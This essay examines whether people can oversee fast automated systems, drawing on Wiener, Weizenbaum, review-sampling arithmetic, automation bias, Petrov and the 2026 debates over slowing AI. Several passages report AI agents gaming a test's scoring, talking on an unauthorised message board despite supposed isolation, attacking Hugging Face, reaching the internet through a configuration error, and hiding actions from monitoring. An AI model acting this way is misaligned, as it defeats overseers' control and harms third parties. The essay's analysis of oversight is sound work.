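People who hand a decision to a machine usually keep the right to overrule it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that this right may be of little use, because the machine can finish before anyone has understood what it is doing. He compared such people to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react and stop.

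### Wiener's argument from speed

Wiener rejected the belief, held by many of his contemporaries, that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. Checkers programs that learned from earlier games could clearly beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and training. Wiener allowed that people might in principle understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but if understanding takes them a month and the machine acts within a second, their criticism comes too late to help.

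An off switch helps only if people know when to use it. Wiener gave the example of a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his body. He also imagined a factory, programmed to make as many bottles as possible, that bankrupts its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory need not be especially fast to do this. The owner is ruined because he gets the news too late, and a weekly sales report would have saved him.

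Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He was thinking partly of nuclear war. Nobody could train a learning machine on enough real wars, so its programmers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might achieve a victory under those rules while destroying the country.

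This advice is good but hard to follow. If Dewey was right that people often discover what they want by seeing what follows from it, they will seldom know their purpose exactly before they start. It is usually easier to limit what a machine can do before somebody checks it.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the best-known of these checkers programs, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" (Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel (1981) still disagreed with Wiener two decades later. In comments to the mathematician P. R. Masani, he called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and complained that people who shared them were blaming the computer for human failings.

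Samuel may be right about where a machine's goals come from, but this does not answer the argument from speed. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner asked, and Samuel could not have predicted his own program's moves. His reply is more useful for deciding who is to blame, since it directs attention to whoever chose the rules and started the machine.

### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

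Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that even a person with plenty of time may be wrong to leave some matters to a computer. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. Just Tech's summary of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains that he distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is calculation, which people can ultimately program, while choosing requires judgement, which can take account of non-mathematical things such as emotions.

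Weizenbaum did not deny that computers could make judicial decisions or psychiatric judgements, sometimes correct ones. He objected that they would make them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". *The Limits of Computation*, an article about him and ELIZA, quotes this passage from his book. The article also shows his debt to Arendt, whom he quoted on government policymakers who "did not judge" but calculated.

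The computer scientist John McCarthy took Weizenbaum's book to say that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied this and said he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence. But he thought its intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs, because a computer would learn about the world through different experiences from a human being's. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with psychotherapy by computer if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and that patients treated by a machine would come to regard themselves as mere objects.

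Weizenbaum's claim that a computer's reasons are always and necessarily unacceptable seems too strong, though some cases support it. A computer might correctly predict from a man's postcode that he is likely to commit another crime, but that would be a bad reason to keep him in prison longer. However, a human judge can also hold a man's address against him, and programmers can leave postcodes out.

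Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding and choosing is still useful for thinking about supervision. A judge with two minutes for each case will probably fall back on a rule of thumb that a computer could also have applied. She has then signed the decision without choosing in Weizenbaum's sense.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents, each of which takes 30 steps an hour that matter, such as making a payment or changing a customer's record. Twenty people check these steps. Each spends two minutes on a step and so checks 30 an hour. The share they see is

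(20 × 30) / (1,000 × 30) = 600 / 30,000 = 2%

To see everything, the company would need 1,000 checkers, one for each agent, and might wonder why it had bought the agents.

If the twenty people pick steps at random, they can learn a good deal about how the agents generally behave. Suppose 1 per cent of the steps are harmful. The chance that an hour's checks include at least one harmful step is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.998

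The company will therefore almost certainly discover within an hour that something is wrong. But the agents take 300 harmful steps in that hour, and the checkers will see about 6 of them.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, make a similar calculation for audits of AI-written research. They want independent auditors to ask the people responsible for the research to explain it without AI help, and to stop any release that depends on it if those people cannot. If a quarter of a laboratory's projects would fail such an audit, 17 random audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

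Rarer faults take much longer to find. If only one step in 10,000 is harmful, the twenty checkers need about 46,000 checks, or 77 hours, to have a 99 per cent chance of seeing one. By then the agents will have taken about 230 harmful steps. Sampling is therefore a good way to find faults that recur, but a poor way to stop a single step from ruining the company, because there is a 98 per cent chance that nobody will check that step.

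Limits set in advance are better at preventing disasters. The company can require approval before an agent pays out more than a certain sum or permanently deletes anything. If only 2 per cent of steps need approval, the twenty people can examine every one before it happens. But somebody has to judge beforehand which steps are dangerous, and a limit on single steps would not have stopped the research head's agent from turning away mostly students.

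The company can also have a program check the steps first. Suppose it stops 90 per cent of the harmful steps and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Each hour it sends 270 harmful steps and 297 harmless ones to the twenty people, which is about as many as they can check. They now see 270 of the 300 harmful steps instead of 6, but nobody looks at the other 30. Those 30 are unlikely to be a random selection, because a program will tend to miss the kinds of harm that its makers did not think of. If it learned from the same data as the agents, it may also make the same mistakes.

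### When a company's output doubled

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, counting their pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. The average active developer's monthly count rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 by April 2026.

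The company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many developers were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that a program reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that a human commented on in review fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment.

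Nothing obviously went wrong. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes after merging them, and they were no more likely to follow their own AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had prevented very little. But as He and colleagues point out, these measures miss some defects and reveal little about how hard the code will be to maintain. They would not capture a security hole that nobody has found yet.

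The AI tools probably caused much of the increase in output, though the developers were not a random sample and chose when to adopt the tools. He and colleagues estimate that the tools multiplied output by about 1.46, rather than 2.09, after adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. The before-and-after comparisons of review show what reviewers did when work piled up, but not how well they could have reviewed it with more time. The company had set a target for merged pull requests but not for careful reading.

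Bodkin and colleagues expect people to lose oversight of AI research in much the same way, because there will be too much work to check long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

### Accepting the machine's answer

A person who does check may still defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to miss what it fails to report. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one looked. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each image that appeared to come from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

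When the suggestion was right, all groups of radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20 per cent of the time, the moderately experienced 25 per cent and even the very experienced only 45 per cent. But no patient's health depended on their answers, and a real system that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40 would soon lose its users' trust.

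A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening had much more encouraging results. In 2025 Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI program marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. Radiologists found 338 cancers with the program and 262 without it, and the program reduced their reading by 44 per cent. Some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the women. But the trial shows that a program that directs people's attention can help them find more of what they are looking for, even if its mistakes sometimes mislead them.

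Less is known about office work, where there is often no test like a biopsy to show who was right. In 2025 Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of how they used it. People who were more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, while those more confident in themselves reported thinking more critically. The survey measured self-reported effort and did not test whether people missed errors. Some who reported thinking less critically may have sensibly saved their effort for harder tasks.

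Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tried to restore some of this effort in *It makes you think*. Their 24 participants used AI to draw up shortlists, and the program suggested criteria for ranking the candidates. Half the participants also saw a "provocation" beside each criterion, a one- or two-sentence warning about its risks or biases. If the program proposed ranking job applicants by unbroken years of employment, a provocation might mention parents who had taken time off.

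The provocations could make people think more critically, but their effect depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much the user knew, and whether the user felt responsible and could act on the warning. The study is too small to show that people drew up better shortlists, and Drosos and colleagues admit that the effect is hard to measure. A language model also wrote the provocations, so participants relied on AI to question the suggestions as well as to make them.

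Accountability might work better than warnings. Bodkin and colleagues cite a flight simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and others, in which airline pilots who felt more accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Bodkin and colleagues hope that the prospect of an audit will have the same effect on AI researchers. But in the version of the study that Mosier published in 1998, telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, so the pilots who already felt accountable may have been more careful to begin with.

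### Losing the skill to check

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. Engineers give the routine work to a machine and leave operators to take over when something unusual happens, but without the routine work operators get too little practice to deal with such events.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported possible evidence of this in 2025. They studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics, in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced AI that highlights growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that may become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

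If the drop is due to lost skill, the doctors lost it remarkably fast. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and the two groups may have differed in ways nobody recorded. When the doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the earlier unaided rate. This suggests that something besides skill had changed, perhaps the patients or the doctors' workload.

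Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin with developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average did not work significantly faster. These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, but they concern people who never acquired a skill rather than experts who lost one.

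In 2015 Shannon Vallor extended the idea to ethics. She argued that practical wisdom depends on practice, so people who leave difficult moral decisions to machines may lose the ability to make them. She called this loss moral deskilling. In the welfare office, if a computer system has sorted the claims for ten years, newer officials may never have decided a borderline one, and they will be poorly prepared to notice when the system treats somebody unfairly.

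Nobody has yet measured moral deskilling the way Budzyń measured adenoma detection. It is not obvious how anyone could, since there is no agreed count of the injustices an official should have found. There is also less reason to expect moral deskilling than a loss of skill at colonoscopy, because officials get some practice in fairness outside work, such as when they settle their children's quarrels, while doctors practise colonoscopy only at work. Vallor herself thought that technology might also help people develop moral skills.

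### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He told them it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warning.

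Petrov had several reasons for doubt. He thought an American surprise attack would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The system was new and he did not fully trust it, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. But he was never certain, and he later recalled feeling relieved only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion. He also said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, and that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education.

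Petrov's case does not prove that a human being must remain in control, though people often cite it as proof. It is only one case, and people remember it because he was right. An officer with the same doubts might have dismissed a real attack that began with five missiles. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation too.

A programmer could have written Petrov's best reason into the system beforehand, as a rule to treat a very small attack as doubtful. In Weizenbaum's terms, this would have turned part of Petrov's choice into a decision. But nobody had written the rule, so Petrov had to notice for himself that the warning made no sense. He could do so because he knew something about American strategy that did not come from the satellites, and because the missiles would have taken long enough to arrive to give him time to think.

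### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably been responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August. OpenAI then moved to contain the agents.

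METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation the same month. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Wiener had warned of this kind of difference between the purpose people want and the one a machine pursues.

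The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate at all, so the first message on the board was already a reason to stop the test. Nobody needed to read all 70,000 messages, which would have taken a person 146 eight-hour days at one message a minute. The case is therefore not a clear example of machines that are too fast for people to follow. Like Wiener's patient with ataxia, OpenAI had the strength to act but lacked information about what its own agents were doing.

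Petrov was in nearly the opposite position. He received an alarm when nothing had happened and had to decide whether to believe it. At OpenAI a great deal had happened, but if any alarm went off, nobody acted on it in time. An automatic alarm for forbidden messages might have prevented most of the damage, but it would also have produced false alarms, which somebody would have had to judge, as Petrov did.

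### Twenty seconds for a target

+972 Magazine reported in April 2024 that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender targeting system marked before authorising a bombing. Its anonymous sources said the officers mostly just checked that the target was a man. The Israeli army disputes this account. It denies using AI to identify militants and says its analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful.

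Outsiders cannot settle which account is true. If the magazine is right, an officer spending 20 seconds on each target could have approved 180 an hour, and his approval would not have been meaningful human control. Even then, the report would not show that people cannot judge such cases. An intelligence officer can investigate one suspect for a week, as armies did before they had such systems, so somebody would have had to decide that 20 seconds was enough.

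### What would show a limit of the mind

The clearest limit is how much one person can attend to in an hour. Training might help a checker examine 40 steps in that time instead of 30, but not 1,500. Reaction time is another limit, and it matters wherever a machine does irreversible harm within a second. Both limits apply only if people let the machine run at full speed. A company can make its agents wait for approval, but it then loses much of the speed it bought them for.

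Most of the other results are evidence of bad arrangements. The software company rewarded output and did not give its reviewers more time. The Polish doctors, if they did lose skill, might have kept it by regularly working without AI. OpenAI failed to notice something that a simple alarm could have detected. Dratsch's experiment is harder to classify. Even very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions more often than not, which may reflect a deep tendency to trust a confident adviser. But they saw the suggestion before forming their own opinion, and the experiment doesn't show how they would have done if they had formed an opinion first.

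A trial could distinguish between the two explanations. Code reviewers would be good subjects because researchers can plant faults and know how many there are. The researchers could give several hundred reviewers the same set of changes, with a planted fault in one out of every twenty, and assign each reviewer at random to spend two minutes on each change, twenty minutes, or as long as they liked. Half of each group would see an AI program's verdict before judging a change. The other half would write down their own verdict before seeing the program's.

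If reviewers found 40 per cent of the faults under the worst conditions and 95 per cent under the best, bad conditions would explain most of the missed faults. If they never found more than 60 per cent, however long they took, this would suggest a limit on what a single reviewer can judge. The researchers should then test whether small teams with better tools found more. To test for deskilling, they could again choose half the reviewers at random, have them work without AI one day a week for six months, and then retest everyone.

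Such a trial needs faults that everyone agrees are faults, so it could not test the judgements that most concerned Weizenbaum, such as how long a man should spend in prison. Researchers could find out whether a judge with twenty minutes notices more of the facts and gives better reasons for her sentence than one with two minutes, but they could not count how many of her sentences were right.

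## Whether people can slow or refuse a technology they are able to build

If people judge more slowly than they invent, they might delay using what they invent. A judge could insist on twenty minutes for each case, and a company could hold up its agents until somebody had read what they proposed to do. But a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't, and governments fear falling behind their enemies. People also have to know which inventions to delay, and early on they usually don't.

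### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, explained why technology is hard to control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, as with chlorofluorocarbons, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

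The dilemma is only a tendency. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead from petrol would slowly poison the public, but the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars did not stop until 2021. Ignorance was not the main reason for the delay. Governments did eventually phase out chlorofluorocarbons.

Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. He advised people to prefer decisions that they can correct quickly and cheaply, and then to keep looking for signs of error. This counts against very large projects that take many years to build and are useless until finished.

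Electricity supply shows how the advice works. Suppose a region uses 10 gigawatts and its planners expect demand to grow by 7 per cent a year, as American demand had done for decades before 1973. In ten years it would need

10 × 1.07¹⁰ ≈ 19.7 gigawatts

so they order 9.7 gigawatts of reactors, which take ten years to build. If demand grows by only 2 per cent a year, the region will need 12.2 gigawatts, and 7.5 gigawatts of the new capacity will stand idle. Planners who chose smaller plants that take two years would at first order only 1.4 gigawatts. After two years they would have about 1 gigawatt too much, and could stop ordering until demand caught up, some five years later.

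In the 1970s a group of public utilities in Washington State began building five nuclear reactors. Costs rose, demand grew much more slowly than the utilities had forecast, and they finished only one. In 1983 they defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. Smaller plants might have produced more expensive electricity, but the extra cost would have been a kind of insurance against a bad forecast.

The advice assumes that somebody will be left to correct the mistake. Under Collingridge's rule, people should choose something else if the worst possible mistake would be unbearable. This puts him fairly close to Jonas's heuristics of fear.

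### Eighty years without nuclear war

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that, besides fearing retaliation, leaders had come to regard nuclear weapons as something a civilised country does not use. Deterrence alone does not easily explain why the United States ruled out a nuclear attack on Iraq in 1991, since Iraq could not have answered one.

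Her best evidence comes from leaders who resented the taboo. According to the minutes of a meeting in March 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy it. They would hardly have said so if the taboo had no practical effect.

But generals also had practical reasons not to use nuclear weapons. Colin Powell, the most senior American officer during the 1991 war, had his staff work out what a nuclear attack on Iraqi troops would involve. They found that it would take a considerable number of small weapons to do serious damage to one armoured division spread out in the desert, and a taboo is easy to keep when breaking it would achieve so little.

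Public opinion only weakly supports the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published a survey in 2017 that asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran. Nearly 60 per cent approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. People may answer a survey more casually than they would make decisions in a real war, but the result suggests that the taboo is stronger among officials than among voters.

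Luck explains cases that a taboo and a fear of retaliation cannot. Those two affect what leaders choose, but they don't prevent a false alarm or keep a captain from losing his nerve. In October 1962, by one crew member's account, the captain of a Soviet submarine harassed by American destroyers ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and another officer calmed him down. All three explanations can be true, since each may apply to different occasions.

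Leaders have been more willing to build nuclear weapons than to use them. Nine states now have them, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963, partly because states such as Sweden decided against a bomb they could probably have built. South Africa built six and then took them apart.

### Biologists and refrigerators

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in animals. After colleagues objected, he put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain kinds of gene-splicing, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

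The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules that matched the precautions to the risk. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The American government issued guidelines the next year and relaxed them as the experiments proved safer than Berg had feared. Collingridge recommended almost exactly this approach in 1980. The episode is less useful as evidence that scientists can avert a disaster, because there probably wasn't one to avert and the pause was short.

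The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required much more, because it ended a profitable industry. Its members agreed to restrict trade in ozone-depleting gases with countries that stayed out, and rich countries later paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. The biggest manufacturer, DuPont, had substitutes to sell and announced in 1988 that it would stop making the old gases. Cheating could also be detected. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and within about two years emissions had fallen again.

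### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a class of weapons that the United States had already given up in 1969. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments in formal charge of the treaty, but within about two years it set up a secret organisation, Biopreparat, to develop such weapons on a larger scale than before. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the Soviet programme.

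In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Many American experts believed them until the 1990s, when President Yeltsin admitted the military's part and scientists showed that the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and a laboratory that breeds anthrax for a weapon looks much like one that breeds it for a vaccine, so a government that complied had no way to prove it. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying about giving up their biological weapons.

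People kept their word in the other three cases, where others would notice if they broke it and keeping it meant giving up little. Everyone would know of a nuclear explosion in a city, and armies had other weapons. Berg's colleagues worked in a few well-known laboratories, many of them on government grants, and lost a few months. Refrigerator makers could use another gas. The Soviet generals expected a real advantage from cheating and had little reason to think anyone would catch them. Four cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that restraint depends more on whether people can observe one another's actions than on how wise they are.

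### The call to slow AI

In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the phrase that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of such agents might be able to take over the whole internet.

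Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair answer to Collingridge's dilemma, since he claims that AI has reached the point where people can see some of the dangers and still change course. His argument also implies that people will have little time between recognizing that they should slow down and losing the chance to do so.

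Anthropic's CEO proposed slowing AI development, not stopping it. His plan was for outside evaluators to work inside each company with an employee's access, for companies in democracies to agree on standards and limits, and for governments to seek an agreement with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also supported the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research would hardly slow and that companies could instead hold back what they release.

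Others thought this much too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw AI too powerful for people to control. Their bill is the only one of these proposals that would refuse a technology rather than delay it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

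### The case against slowing

President Trump rejected an AI slowdown within two days of CEOs calling for one, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that Trump sees AI as a contest with China, wants as little regulation as possible, and has allies who call the companies' worries overblown or self-serving. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that his company had independently delayed a model over safety concerns.

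Zuckerberg's argument works for dangers that a company can see in its own model and would suffer the harm from itself. It does not cover dangers that mostly harm other people, or companies that are less careful than Meta says it was.

The argument from China is more serious, and Amodei accepts part of it, since he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. How much harm a delay would do depends on how far ahead the American companies are. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to restrain China. Amodei wants to keep restricting the sale of advanced chips, for instance. But these restrictions make agreement with China harder, because its government has some reason to be suspicious when the same person asks it to slow down and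 wants to deny it chips. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's development.

Waiting also means more deaths if AI leads to new medicines. Amodei says his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. People who want to slow down cannot dismiss this, though training one model a few months later would not necessarily delay every cure by as long.

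Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a reasonable version of the complaint about self-interest. He accepts that competition is making AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning and doubts that the industry should police itself. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening people so that it could write the rules. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI in public. Karpf's and Sacks's complaints are reasons to let someone other than Amodei set the pace, but they don't show that the pace is safe.

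### What one company can know about another

OpenAI said in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals kept comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. To each of them, slowing together is worth 3, racing while the other slows is worth 2, racing together is worth 1, and slowing alone is worth 0. If a company thinks its rival will slow with probability p, it does better to slow when

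3p > 2p + (1 − p)

which means when p is greater than one half. These companies are not greedy. They both want to slow down, and will still race if they don't trust each other.

If racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2, the right-hand side becomes 3p + 1, which is always larger, so each company will race whatever it expects the other to do. In the first situation, where racing alone is worth 2, evaluators inside both companies could solve the problem, because each company could learn that the other had really slowed. In the second, where it is worth 4, the companies would also need penalties. Amodei and Altman speak as though they were in the first situation, but shareholders may put them in the second.

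The agreement that companies actually signed offers little of either. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord is not a law, and it names no common auditor or testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", and sums up its terms as pressing ahead and self-policing. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

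Arendt thought promises were the best remedy for an uncertain future, and this is a promise of a sort. But it doesn't commit anyone to slowing down, and it is far less definite than the promise the Soviet Union made in 1972.

### What had held by December

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, the company cut off internet access, had teams of agents try to break out, and fixed the flaws they found. Two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they said on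 22 October that they had not verified this. The pause seems to have been useful, but it was short, and OpenAI alone decided when to end it.

Anthropic let METR's researchers see internal data and interview staff for an analysis that METR published on 5 November. The researchers found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The finding shows how much acceleration a slowdown would have to reverse, but it does not show that Amodei broke his word, because METR had already begun its work when he published his September essay.

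On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building its next model, from November to at least January. He said no incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes his view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

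That is true of the race between companies, but less so of the gap between AI and the people who have to control it. A company working at twice last year's pace makes 104 weeks of last year's progress in a year. If it stopped completely for six weeks, it would still make 92 weeks of progress, 77 per cent more than the year before. Anthropic has in fact continued with smaller research, though UA.News reports that it has also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to making them safer.

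Outsiders also cannot verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day when pretraining begins, and that the company kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. Amodei says evaluators have begun work inside Anthropic. If they are allowed to publish what they see, they could answer the complaint about the dates.

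### A speed limit for machines that build machines

Anthropic has also adopted a more direct limit on speed. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every such company, and UA.News reports that he compares this to the control rods in a reactor.

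The effect of a required wait between models depends on how fast the cycle would otherwise run. If a company takes 90 days to use one model to build the next, a 14-day wait stretches the cycle to 104 days and cuts the number of models it can build in a year by about 13 per cent. If AI shortened the work to one day, the same wait would cut the number from 365 to 24. A 90-day wait would allow no more than about four generations a year, however fast the machines became, and would give people three months to examine each. The rule is therefore mild now but would become strict if AI greatly sped up the work, which is the case Wiener feared.

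The rule limits how often the models improve, but not how much they improve each time. It also exempts safety research, and the company decides which research qualifies. A law would help with this second weakness if it let an outside agency decide instead.

Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed to limit the size of the steps instead. Their *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI the same day, called for limits on how capable AI becomes compared with people. Their reason, quoted in The Business Times, is that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", a concern similar to Arendt's. They would measure progress partly by how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate this differently. They would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future by building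 it, though nobody has had to test that preference yet.

By early December no American law required any of this. The Business Times thought such a law had become more likely since the Democrats' midterm victories.

### What would count against each theory

This record is evidence against Ellul's strong claim that people always end up adopting the most efficient technique. Governments gave up chlorofluorocarbons, and armies have not used nuclear weapons in war for eighty years. Ellul could reply that people only exchanged one technique for another. To refute that reply, people would have to give up, for decades, something that had no good substitute, for example through a lasting ban on superintelligence.

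Winner's milder theory, that large organisations adjust their purposes to the means they have, fits the events of 2026 better. Two companies have called for slower development while continuing to compete. It would count against the theory if a regulator ordered one of them to withhold a finished, profitable model and the company obeyed without getting the order reversed or the rule rewritten.

Jonas was right that people can act on a forecast of harm, as Berg did and as governments did over the ozone layer. His advice to give bad forecasts more weight than good ones would look worse if the companies waited two years under inspection, found no danger they had missed, and a medicine came two years late as a result. Even then, he could say that the companies had not known this beforehand.

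Trump's case would be much stronger if a Chinese company overtook the Americans during a delay and then proved careless. American companies would weaken it just as much if they slowed down under inspection, kept their lead and used the time to fix faults like the ones METR and Redwood found.

Anthropic's delay will be a smaller test in January. Amodei has said it will last longer if he is not satisfied with the work on security and alignment. If the company's internal evaluators say this work is unfinished and pretraining begins anyway, it will be hard to keep believing that companies can pace themselves.
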